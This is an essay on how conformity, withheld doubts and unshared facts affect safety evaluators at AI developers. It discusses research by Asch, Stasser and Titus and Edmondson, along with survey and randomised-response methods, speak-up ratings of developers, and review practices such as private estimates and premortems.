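In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a majority that was obviously wrong. In each session, one student joined a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. On 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The students went along with the wrong answer on about 37% of these rounds, whereas people who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group.

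When Asch told one of his helpers to give the correct answers, the students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to about 9%, when a helper chose a line that was further off than the majority's, so apparently just hearing somebody break the agreement helped a good deal.

Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 participants and published the results in 2023 as *The Power of Social Influence*. Each participant faced five helpers, and the error rate was 33%, close to Asch's, so the effect isn't limited to American students in the 1950s. Paying people for correct answers reduced the error rate to 25%. The researchers also tried political statements, on which no answer was obviously correct, and participants went along with the group 38% of the time.

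The two experiments don't show that a third of safety staff would sign a report they know to be false. Participants in both gave the right answer on most rounds, and they had no expertise to defend and nothing important to lose. On the other hand, they would probably never see the group again, whereas an evaluator has to keep working with her colleagues.

The effect of payment may also depend on how hard the question is. In a 1996 experiment, Robert Baron and colleagues asked people to identify suspects they had seen only briefly. Raising the stakes made people conform less when the task was easy but more when it was difficult. In the difficult task, they probably wanted to be right and took the others' answers as the best available guide. Judging whether a filter is robust is much more like the difficult task. If that result carries over, telling a safety team how much depends on its judgement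 could make its members rely on each other more.

When Asch interviewed the students who gave in, some said they had known the right answer but hadn't wanted to stand out. More of them had come to doubt themselves and decided the majority was probably right. Psychologists call the first effect *normative* influence, because it comes from wanting to fit in, and the second *informational* influence, because people treat the group's opinion as evidence.

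In one variation, the student wrote his answers down while the others still spoke aloud, and his errors fell by roughly two thirds. So students had often gone along with the group without believing its answer. But some errors remained even when the answers were private, which suggests that some students had changed their minds.

A colleague who signed the draft to avoid a fuss might give his real view if asked in private. One who has come to believe that the test was adequate will say so in private too, so the team would have needed to ask him before he learned what the others thought.

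Colleagues' opinions are often useful evidence, so an evaluator who disagrees with two experienced people should consider whether she has missed something. But their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. If the second colleague signed because the first had signed, and the first signed because the head of safety had already praised the testing, only the head of safety's opinion was formed independently.

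### When nobody hears the missing fact

A team can also reach a bad decision when everyone is candid and nobody is conforming. Suppose the warning signs about the filter are spread across four people instead of all being known to the evaluator.

| Fact | Who knows it | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers failed to beat the filter in forty hours | Everyone | Release |
| The filter stopped every attack kept from earlier tests | Everyone | Release |
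| The filter rarely blocks harmless questions | Everyone | Release |
| The red-teamers sent only single requests | Evaluator only | Delay |
| Outsiders beat the last filter over a dozen turns | First colleague only | Delay |
| The new model keeps track of much longer conversations | Second colleague only | Delay |
| The test plan is unchanged from the last launch | Manager only | Delay |

Four people meeting to decide on a release may each know the same three reasons to release and a different reason to wait, so each arrives in favour of release. Together they have four reasons to wait, and these are stronger in combination than separately. For example, one person may know that the testers sent only single requests, which may seem like a minor limitation until someone else mentions that the last filter failed in long conversations. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because no member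 of the group can see the best choice until they pool what they know.

Group discussion tends to favour what everybody already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the hidden-profile experiment in 1985, explained part of this with probability. If *n* people know a fact and each independently has a chance *p* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one half, a fact known to all four people in a meeting comes up about 94% of the time, and a fact known to only one of them comes up 50% of the time. If each of the four knows a different reason for delay, and they mention these independently, all four reasons come up in only about 6% of meetings. A fact that only one person knows is also less convincing, because nobody else can confirm it.

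In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students, none of whom had power over another's career, chose between three candidates for student president. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate it showed to be best. When each student read only part of it, with the best candidate's strengths spread among them, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him.

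*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, where the information needed to find the right answer is split among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of the information only one member had made better decisions.

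These figures show how badly groups do when the facts are spread this way, but not how often that happens at work, because the experimenters arranged the facts on purpose. It seems likely enough at an AI developer, where different people run the tests, build the filter and follow outside attacks, and where the developer restricts who may see what. Somebody has to ask each of them what they know that isn't in the draft. A promise of protection wouldn't prompt the first colleague to mention the dozen turns, because he doesn't know that they matter.

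### Studies of AI workplaces

None of the research discussed so far looked at people who build AI. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It studied 16 people in four existing teams. Three of the teams, with 12 people in total, came from two large technology and media companies, and the fourth was a group of four activists. Each team spent an hour and a half playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with real discussions of ethics at work.

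The company staff described a fairly high bar for raising a concern. One felt she should raise a concern only if it was "significant enough". Another said it was hard to speak against a new technology in large meetings where colleagues greeted it with a stream of admiring messages and emojis. A third, who had been told she was too negative, was trying to be a team player by voicing disagreement only on the things she felt most strongly about.

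Although nobody had threatened them, these people limited their criticism to protect their standing, much as Milliken's interviewees did. This can seem reasonable to each person and still leave decision-makers badly informed, because people seldom feel strongly about a narrow test until something goes wrong.

Staff also tended to treat some subjects as out of scope, saying that time was short or that engineers had dismissed a scenario as an edge case that would never happen. The evaluator could easily be told the same about long conversations in languages other than English. Staff also described informational influence, which means doubting your own judgment because others seem to know more. One woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong to her, she would wonder whether she was the one mistaken.

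Several participants said they spoke more freely when their managers were absent. But the one company team that played with its manager reported little self-censorship. Its members worked in a formal ethics role and regarded each other as peers.

One episode in the game resembles a hidden profile. A card reading "random crashes" prompted a man to mention that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, although they worked on physical systems and often discussed safety. Widder and colleagues don't suggest that he had kept quiet out of fear. The game also helped some players discover which colleagues shared their concerns, which could matter a good deal if one ally has anything like the effect that Asch measured. But the researchers doubted that talking freely about imaginary products would change real ones. One participant had seen people become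 defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) focused more on what happens after someone speaks up. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Product teams were generally kind to the ethics staff, but the staff had no authority to require changes, and the teams had launch dates to meet. Whether a problem got fixed depended on the skill and persistence of the person who raised it, and on their relationship with the product team.

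Ali and colleagues describe an "individualisation of risk", in which the company may benefit if an ethics worker prevents a harmful launch, but she is the one who suffers if people come to see her as an obstacle. One man who started his company's AI ethics work later left. He had realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to report it himself, and that nothing protected him. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

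Some barriers give staff good reason to believe that objecting is futile. An intern said that his company wanted concrete proof that ignoring a harm would lose it more money than preventing it, and he never saw anyone produce such proof. He also had three bosses in three months. Such frequent reorganisations can undo an objector's work, because the manager she has persuaded moves to another team.

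The researchers also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced near a launch because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been right about his own products, but a director who hears of no problems can't tell whether the company is well managed or staff have stopped reporting them.

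These studies describe how silence works in some AI teams, but they can't show how common it is. Interviews could overstate the problem if frustrated people are more willing to take part, or understate it if the most constrained people refuse. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

Both studies also date from before 2025, and neither focused on teams testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks. Their participants worked largely on matters such as fairness and product ethics. Safety evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic now have a written framework that calls for their reports before a launch, which many of those participants lacked. A framework gives staff a way to raise objections, but it won't help someone who has already decided that her concern isn't significant enough. No comparable interview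 study of a frontier safety team seems to have appeared since. The evidence from 2026 is mostly journalism and accounts by former staff, and it covers fear more than conformity or unshared facts.

### Conformity inside the safety team

Safety staff can feel pressure to go along with the majority opinion on their own team, as well as the pressure from an impatient company that most accounts describe. Many people join a safety team because they already think that advanced AI is very dangerous, and some of them move in the same social circles and read the same forums. One of Coxon's former colleagues wrote that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying. This is good evidence that the concern was widely shared, but it also suggests that disagreeing might have been awkward.

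In such a team, the unwelcome view may be that a risk is overstated. Suppose another evaluator at the same developer reviews a test in which the model answered questions about growing a dangerous virus. The draft says the model could substantially help an amateur. He thinks the questions tested textbook knowledge and left out the laboratory work, which is the difficult part. Like the criticism of the filter test, his argument is that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. But his colleagues may suspect him of making excuses for the company or of not taking the danger seriously.

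He has less to fear from executives than she does, because product managers would probably be delighted with his conclusion. He risks losing the respect of his peers, who in a small field may matter as much to his next job as his manager does. Protection from retaliation by management would hardly help him with that.

*Power and Play* contains a small sign of this pressure. One of the activists said she felt she had to stay on topic and raise critical points because the others were such a critical group, and that she would have joked more in different company. Her remark shows that a group of critics can have a norm of its own, though one remark about a card game doesn't show that safety researchers suppress doubts about AI risk. Psychologists have also often found that people who lean the same way on a question lean further after discussing it.

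Staff on some teams may be less likely to stay silent or go along with the group. Safety researchers openly disagree about how likely catastrophe is and which methods work, and Anthropic's procedure includes asking colleagues to look for weaknesses in a draft Risk Report. A majority may also be right. If nine evaluators independently conclude that a model is dangerous, the tenth should take that seriously, and outsiders shouldn't mistake their agreement for conformity.

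Overstating a risk still does damage, because it uses up testing time that might be needed for a neglected danger and gives executives a reason to discount the next warning. If the virus test makes the danger look greater than it is and nobody on the team says so, a product manager will eventually point it out. The launch reviewers may then be less inclined to believe the evaluator who wants a week's delay for the filter.

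## Finding out whether staff feel able to speak

A developer can survey its evaluators about whether they hold back doubts, but a reassuring result doesn't establish that they speak openly. Evaluators who keep a doubt from their manager may also leave it out of the survey, either because they fear the manager will recognise their answers or because they think nobody will act on them.

### Edmondson's seven statements

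Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced what became the standard measure of psychological safety. Team members rate seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Four of them are:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
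- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

The other statements are about whether people reject those who are different, whether anyone would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts, and whether the team values her skills. Three of the seven statements are negative, so the researcher reverses their scores before averaging. Mixing positive and negative statements limits the bias from people who agree with everything.

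Edmondson tested the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 people in 51 teams completed her survey. Members of the safer teams reported more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and speaking up to test assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The same people rated both safety and learning behaviour, which may have inflated the correlation. When managers outside the team rated its learning behaviour, the correlation was still 0.60.

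She analysed the answers by team because psychological safety is supposed to be a belief that team members share. Three of the company's teams prepared brochures for dealers, and outside managers thought they had roughly equal support, but they scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 for psychological safety. A company-wide average would have hidden these differences. A member of the lowest-scoring team said that its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

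Before averaging answers by team, Edmondson checked that members of the same team gave similar answers. She used the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between teams. It was 0.39 for psychological safety but 0.03 for people's own motivation, so a team average for motivation would have given almost no information about the team.

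Even at 0.39, most of the variation was between people on the same team. If nine members of a safety team score 6 and the tenth scores 1, the average is 5.5, slightly above the 5.25 average for Edmondson's teams. Yet the tenth person may be the only one who has ever disagreed with the manager. A developer should therefore look at the spread of the answers as well as the average.

Her study covered one company at one time, so it could not show whether feeling safe led people to speak up, speaking up without being punished made them feel safe, or both. Later research does show that the pattern is common. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer tended to share more information, learn more and perform better. The link with performance remained after the researchers allowed for people's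 relationship with their leader and their engagement with their work. But many of the underlying studies asked the same people how safe they felt and how they behaved at the same time.

### What a high score can miss

Edmondson's statements are about the team and don't mention the boss or the executives. The evaluator could truthfully say that her colleagues help her and forgive her mistakes, and still be unwilling to criticise her manager's test at Wednesday's launch review. A developer could add a statement about that situation, such as "I could tell the launch review that a test my manager designed was inadequate."

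The scale also can't show whether people raise true warnings. A colleague who has lost his doubts, or who doesn't realise that what he knows matters, would probably rate the team as very safe. Members of a team can feel completely safe speaking up and still miss a serious problem or raise many concerns that turn out to be wrong.

A question about a recent event is more informative. The developer could ask, "Before the last launch, did you have a doubt about the safety evidence that you didn't raise with anyone who could act on it?" Staff can answer this with a fact, and the developer can then ask those who kept quiet why they did. The question still misses people who never had a doubt.

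Someone has to know what the real problems were to find out whether warnings about them get through. A developer could plant a flaw in a draft test report, for example by leaving out a whole type of attack, and see whether anyone objects before the review. A few such trials would give little evidence of how often staff speak up, and staff who discovered them might trust the company less. The developer would also have to keep the flawed report from influencing a real launch.

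### Anonymity in a team of eight

Survey firms commonly withhold results for groups with fewer than about five respondents. This stops a manager from reading one person's answers directly, but he may still be able to work them out. Suppose a team of eight averages 5.5 on a statement. A new evaluator joins, and in the next survey the nine average 5.0. If nobody else changed their answer, the total rose from 44 to 45, so she must have answered 1.

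A minimum group size also doesn't protect anonymity when everyone gives the same answer. If a team's average is 1.0 on a scale that starts at 1, the manager knows that every member answered 1. Background questions can also identify people, because there may be only one biologist in the London office who joined last year.

Written comments are the easiest to trace. A colleague may recognise a favourite phrase or a spelling habit, and a company that builds language models could probably compare a comment with thousands of internal messages. The content can also identify the writer, for example if only four people know how the red-teamers tested the filter. An intermediary can paraphrase the comments, but a paraphrase like "one respondent had concerns about testing" is too vague for anyone to know what to fix.

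Raising the minimum group size to ten would protect people better, but a team of eight would never see its own results. Pooling several teams solves that problem but may hide that people are afraid of one manager.

Staff may answer differently when an outsider runs the survey. Most of Edmondson's respondents put their answers in sealed envelopes, which company staff collected and posted to her unopened. Of the 496 people she approached, 86% replied. Two teams returned nothing, possibly because they were too busy, as they said.

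Staff may be franker with an outside researcher, who doesn't set their pay. They may also be more guarded if they worry about revealing company secrets, especially since the October dismissals at OpenAI. Asking the same question in an internal survey and through an outside researcher can be useful. If 85% of staff tell the personnel department that they can raise safety concerns, but only 60% tell an outside researcher the same thing, the difference suggests that some people don't trust the internal survey.

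### Hiding each answer behind a coin toss

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a way to protect respondents even from the person who runs the survey. One later version uses a coin. Suppose a developer asks its 60 safety staff whether they withheld a doubt before the last launch. Each person tosses a coin in private, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" whatever the truth is if it lands tails.

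Now suppose 39 of the 60 say yes, which is 65%. About half of the staff will have said yes because of the coin. If *t* is the true share who withheld a doubt, the expected share of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5*t*, so the estimate is

*t* = (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30, or 30%.

A manager who saw the evaluator's "yes" could not tell whether she had withheld anything. If 30% of respondents have withheld something, slightly fewer than half of those who answer "yes" are among them. A "no" does reveal that the person has withheld nothing, but nobody minds revealing that.

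This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 60), or about 6.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 to get the estimate doubles this to 12.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 54%. The developer now knows that some people probably held back, but not whether it was a handful or half the staff.

If the developer had asked directly and 18 of the 60 had honestly said yes, the estimate would also be 30%, with an interval of about 18% to 42%. The coin method would need around 260 people to produce an interval that narrow. These intervals treat the 60 as a sample from a larger workforce. If they are the entire safety staff and all answer honestly, a direct question gives the exact figure, while the coin method still has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way from the tosses alone.

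But people may not answer a direct question honestly. If half of the 18 deny having withheld a doubt, the direct survey gives 15%, with an interval of about 6% to 24%. That interval doesn't contain the true figure, even though it looks more precise than the coin method's.

Randomised response depends on people following the instructions. Some won't, perhaps because they dislike saying yes when the true answer is no or because they suspect a trick. If a random tenth of the staff ignored the coin and always said no, the expected estimate would fall from 30% to 17%.

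The method is almost useless in a small team. Suppose nobody in a team of eight has withheld anything. There is still a 36% chance that the coin flips will lead five or more of them to say yes, and the developer would conclude that at least a quarter of the team had held back. It is equally likely that three or fewer will say yes, which gives an estimate below zero. The method is better suited to a whole company, or at least a large department. In a small team, the developer will probably learn more from a confidential conversation between staff and someone they trust than from any statistical technique.

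### Counting what people do

A developer can also look at behaviour, which avoids some of the problems with surveys but creates others.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Concerns raised per quarter | The number rises when staff trust the process more, but also when the safety work gets worse |
| Time to an answer | A manager can answer every concern within a day by rejecting it |
| Decisions changed after an objection | Staff may raise only the objections they expect to win |
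| Objections that come to light only after an incident | They cover only the cases that went wrong, and people may remember their doubts as firmer than they were |
| Exit interviews | People who leave may want a good reference, or may be angry, and the interviews miss everyone who stays |

These measures become even less reliable if managers' pay depends on them. A manager whose bonus depends on few complaints can discourage people from complaining, and one who needs many can ask the team to report trivial things.

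The number of concerns raised is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on both how many problems staff notice and how likely they are to report each one. Four reports in a quarter could mean that staff noticed five problems and reported most of them, or noticed forty and reported a tenth.

Zero reports could mean that there was nothing to report, that nobody noticed the problems, or that people noticed and kept quiet. If staff have three doubts in a quarter and a 20% chance of reporting each one, there is a 51% chance that nobody reports anything. A developer can therefore learn very little from one quarter without reports. Several such quarters in a row are more suspicious, particularly at a company that launches models every few weeks.

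Edmondson had seen this difficulty in an earlier study of hospital teams. Nurses in some teams discussed medication errors openly, while nurses in others kept them to themselves. One nurse in a more fearful team said, "You get put on trial!" If the hospital had judged teams by the number of errors they reported, it might have praised her team for reporting few.

To make sense of a low number, a developer needs another source of information about the problems. Suppose an outside evaluator finds ten weaknesses in the company's tests over a year. The developer can ask staff confidentially whether they had already noticed each weakness and, if so, whom they had told. If they had noticed eight and reported two, people are holding back. If they had noticed none, the company may need better testers, or to bring together people who each know part of the problem.

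A developer can also check its records against complaints that reach regulators or the press. If the records contain no trace of a complaint, the developer should find out whether the person never raised it internally or a manager never recorded it. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That figure covers only people who eventually went to a regulator, so it can't show how many employees said nothing to anyone.

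### How outsiders rate the developers

Outsiders have far less information, and most of what they can compare is written policy. Stelling and colleagues included "speak-up culture" among the 65 criteria they used to score developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic received 90% and xAI 75% on this criterion, both high for a study in which the best overall score was Anthropic's 34%. But the researchers looked only at written commitments throughout the study, and did not assess how good those commitments were.

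xAI looks very different in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit released in July. The index scores nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 features, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, and the other four companies scored 0.5 or less. The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy.

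xAI's scores in the two assessments can differ without either being wrong, because a company can endorse speaking up in its safety framework and publish hardly anything about how it would handle a report. An xAI employee can't learn from either score what would happen if she objected to a launch.

The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies a score of zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. It looked for regular figures such as report outcomes, investigation times, rates of retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported. It also found no company that actively monitors for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. The developers may collect some of this information privately, but outsiders can't check it. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are much more open about their internal reporting systems, so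 publishing this information would be feasible.

A separate part of the index covers conduct and gives, as an example of best practice, an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is sensible to ask for, but a company could pass without having a candid workforce. Suppose 45 of 60 safety staff respond and 36 of them agree. The company can report 80%, but if the 15 who didn't respond are all afraid to speak, the true figure is 60%. The statement also covers only fear, so someone who is sure that nobody will listen could honestly agree with it.

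The index relies heavily on publicly known lawsuits, dismissals, resignations and leaks to judge how companies actually behave. It found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, all of which scored close to zero for their policies. This lack of cases is as hard to interpret as a quarter in which staff file no reports. The institute also treats few leaks as a good sign if companies deal with problems internally, but leaks can also be rare because employees are afraid.

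A company's conduct can also be worse than its policy. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company's suppression of dissent undermined them. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover the dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn.

### What staff will tell a compliance reviewer

Outsiders can learn more if the company gives them access. In a *compliance review*, an independent organisation checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management, but that some will probably withhold or alter what they know.

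Part of the reason is the usual fear and sense of futility, but some pressures are specific to a review. If the reviewer finds that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, the finding could help someone sue the company for negligence. Employees may also worry that answering a question would breach a confidentiality agreement, or they may protect one another. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and point out that a launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

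They propose several remedies:

- The company can offer anonymous surveys or reporting systems.
- Reviewers can hold private interviews and make the promise of anonymity credible.
- Management can tell staff what they should share with the reviewer and what their confidentiality agreements really cover.
- The company can protect people who report that it has broken its framework.
- It can pay bonuses for compliance and penalise non-compliance.

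Clear instructions on what to share, such as Anthropic's guidance to employees about METR, are probably the easiest of these to provide. Private interviews need some care. If the reviewer speaks to only three people and then criticises the filter test, the manager will suspect those three. Interviewing the whole team, or a random selection from several teams, makes it harder to trace a remark.

The bonuses could easily backfire. If a team gets more money when the reviewer finds that it has complied, its members have a reason to hide breaches, and the paper itself warns about this kind of shared reward. It would be safer to reward people for disclosing a breach, or at least to make sure that a disclosure doesn't cost their colleagues a bonus. The paper draws largely on auditing in other industries and does not test any of these measures at an AI developer.

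Reviewers have their own reasons to avoid bad news. The developer may be a large client they want to keep, or may buy other services from them. An employee who suspects this has less reason to risk being frank.

Even a frank employee and an independent reviewer could miss the problem with the filter. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, meaning whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. The developer may have complied with its framework by running a safeguard test, writing a report and listing limited coverage as a limitation. The evaluator could truthfully answer every question about those steps without saying that the test could not have shown whether the filter fails. To learn this, the reviewer would have to ask a more open question, such as what the evaluator would have tested with another week.

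## Getting disagreement into the open before a decision

The evaluator will have to interrupt Wednesday's launch review to say that her manager's test was too narrow, unless whoever runs the meeting asks for doubts first. There are several ways to ask, most of which take little effort. A few have decent evidence behind them, though much of it comes from studies of students and hospital staff. Any of these methods can become a routine in which people say only what they would have said anyway.

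### Private estimates before the meeting

Each reviewer first reads the evidence alone and writes down how likely the safeguard is to fail, her main reason, and what finding would change her mind. She sends this to a coordinator with no stake in the launch date, who shares no answers until everyone has replied. This prevents reviewers from copying each other's estimates, and a reviewer who has written 40% needs some reason to say 10% in the meeting.

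Asch's students conformed much less when they wrote their answers down. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions over several rounds. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together but did not become more accurate as a group. They still grew more confident. These students had no expertise and no careers at stake, so the effect on launch reviewers could be weaker or stronger.

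The coordinator has to ask a precise question. "Is the filter robust?" could mean robust against amateurs or experts, for a week or a year. It would be better to ask how likely it is that, within three months of release, someone outside the company will get past the filter and obtain detailed help with a biological weapon.

Suppose eight reviewers answer that question about the evaluator's filter. The head of safety and one other reviewer write 5%, and the evaluator writes 60%. The table compares the eight answers with those of a panel that largely agrees, and with what the same eight people might say if the head of safety spoke first.

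| Situation | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight write privately | 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 15 | 22.5 |
| A panel that largely agrees | 20, 20, 20, 20, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| The head of safety says "5%" first | 5, 5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5, 32.5 | 10 | 13.75 |

An executive who receives only the mean can't tell the eight reviewers from the panel whose members all see a moderate risk. More discussion would probably change little in that panel. Among the eight, though, some think the filter is nearly safe and one thinks it will probably fail, so somebody may know something the others don't.

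The choice of average can also decide the outcome. If the company releases a model only when the estimated chance of failure is below 20%, the filter passes on the median but fails on the mean. The median would still be 15% if the evaluator had written 95%, because it doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is. The company should therefore choose its rule before it sees the estimates, or somebody will be tempted to pick the average that permits the launch.

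The last row assumes that everyone moves halfway towards the head of safety's 5%. The mean falls by almost nine points, although nobody has learned anything about the filter. Real people would move by different amounts, and some would not move at all. But if nobody wrote down an estimate beforehand, the company could not find out how far they had moved.

The decision-maker should receive:

- the exact question and all eight estimates, from before the discussion and again after it
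- the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates, in the words of the people who gave them
- any test that could settle the disagreement, with its cost in time
- the reviewers' recommendation, and the objection of anyone who rejects it

In this case the executive would learn that three of eight reviewers put the chance of failure at 30% or more, that nobody had tested long conversations, and that a week of testing would show whether that gap matters. The coordinator can leave out the names, but in a group of eight the evaluator's reason may well identify her.

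Private estimates lose their value when reviewers settle on them in advance. This can happen when a manager holds a "pre-alignment" meeting, or when reviewers learn that any estimate above 10% brings a tiresome call from the product team. If every estimate at every launch is 10%, the coordinator should ask some reviewers how they arrived at it.

### Letting the most senior person speak last

Once the discussion starts, the chair can ask the most junior reviewer to speak first and the head of safety to speak last, so that people give their opinions before they learn which one the head would prefer. American military law addresses the same problem by requiring the members of a court-martial to vote by secret written ballot and having the junior member count the votes.

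Speaking last helps little if everyone already knows what the senior person thinks. The head of safety has told the executives that testing went well, and his staff have probably heard. To reduce the influence of his view, he would have to say he might be wrong and ask a specific question, such as "Which attacks would you have tried with another week?"

In the best-known study of such invitations, Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson (2006) surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. They introduced the term *leader inclusiveness* for leaders' words and actions that invite and show appreciation for other people's contributions. Physicians generally felt safest speaking up, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. In units where staff rated the physician leaders as more inclusive, people felt safer, and their professional status made less difference to how safe they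 felt. Staff were also more engaged in improving care in units where they felt safer.

The researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not show that the leaders' invitations caused the difference. Leaders may find it easier to be gracious when their staff already speak freely. All the units had also joined a quality improvement programme, so their leaders may have been unusually open to suggestions. Hospitals also have a formal ranking of professions that AI developers lack. An evaluator and her manager may have the same degree, though the manager still influences her pay.

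An invitation to disagree usually becomes a formality when it comes too late. If a chair asks "Any concerns?" two minutes before the end of a meeting, anyone who raises one risks delaying everybody's next meeting. Staff also notice how a leader treats people who speak up. If the head of safety answers the first doubt about a test with a ten-minute defence of it, others will probably keep their doubts to themselves.

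### Asking what each person knows that the others don't

After the private estimates, the chair can ask each reviewer in turn for one relevant fact that isn't in the draft report. Someone writes each fact where everyone can see it, and nobody argues with any of them until everyone has spoken. This is meant to uncover hidden profiles, in which facts known only to some members would point the group to a better decision if they were shared.

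The chair should ask each person about their own work. She might ask the red-teamer what he didn't try, the engineer what changed in the new model, and the analyst how outsiders beat the last filter. The analyst would then mention that they used a dozen turns of conversation, because that answers her question, even though he sees no connection to the test.

It also helps if everyone knows who has special knowledge of what. In a 1995 experiment, Garold Stasser and colleagues gave students different clues to a fictional murder. When the researchers announced to the whole group which member knew more about which suspect, groups discussed more of the clues that only one member had seen. However, the students had their clues in front of them, while a reviewer at an AI developer has to recall a fact, realise it is relevant, and be free to share it with everyone in the room.

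Rounds of this kind become less useful when people use their turn to summarise the draft or say they have nothing to add. One remedy is to collect the facts in writing along with the private estimates, so that the chair can see before the meeting who left the space blank and ask them a more pointed question. But if she requires everyone to contribute a fact each time, she will mostly get trivia.

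### Imagining that the launch has already failed

In Harvard Business Review (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein popularised the *premortem*, in which team members assume that their plan has failed badly and explain why. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the usual steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. The team members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the team has recorded every reason, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

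For the filter, the announcement might be "It is March, and a journalist has obtained weapon instructions from our model. How did she do it?" The evaluator can reply that the journalist spread her request over a dozen messages. That answers the question without the evaluator having to tell the room that her manager designed a poor test. In one of Klein's examples, retold by Collins, a team was developing software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a previously silent member said the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. It then emerged that the developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

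In Klein's version, the project manager reads out a reason first, which seems to break the rule that the most senior person speaks last. This does less damage here because everyone has already written a list. A manager who begins with a flaw in his own work also makes it easier for others to mention that flaw, but if he begins with a supplier's failure, the others may politely stay on that subject.

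The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein relies on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and claims that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that the researchers found people produced about 30% *more* reasons, but did not check whether those reasons were any good. The increase came from treating the event as certain, so a team may do just as well by assuming that the filter will definitely fail next spring as by pretending that it already has.

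Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested the whole premortem method in a five-condition experiment with 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students went on to propose solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan warrants it, and the recovery could be a problem at a launch review, because a team might be reassured by fixes that nobody has tested.

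An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes, is more relevant to engineers. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored their answers without knowing which method a team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the rare, severe problems that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

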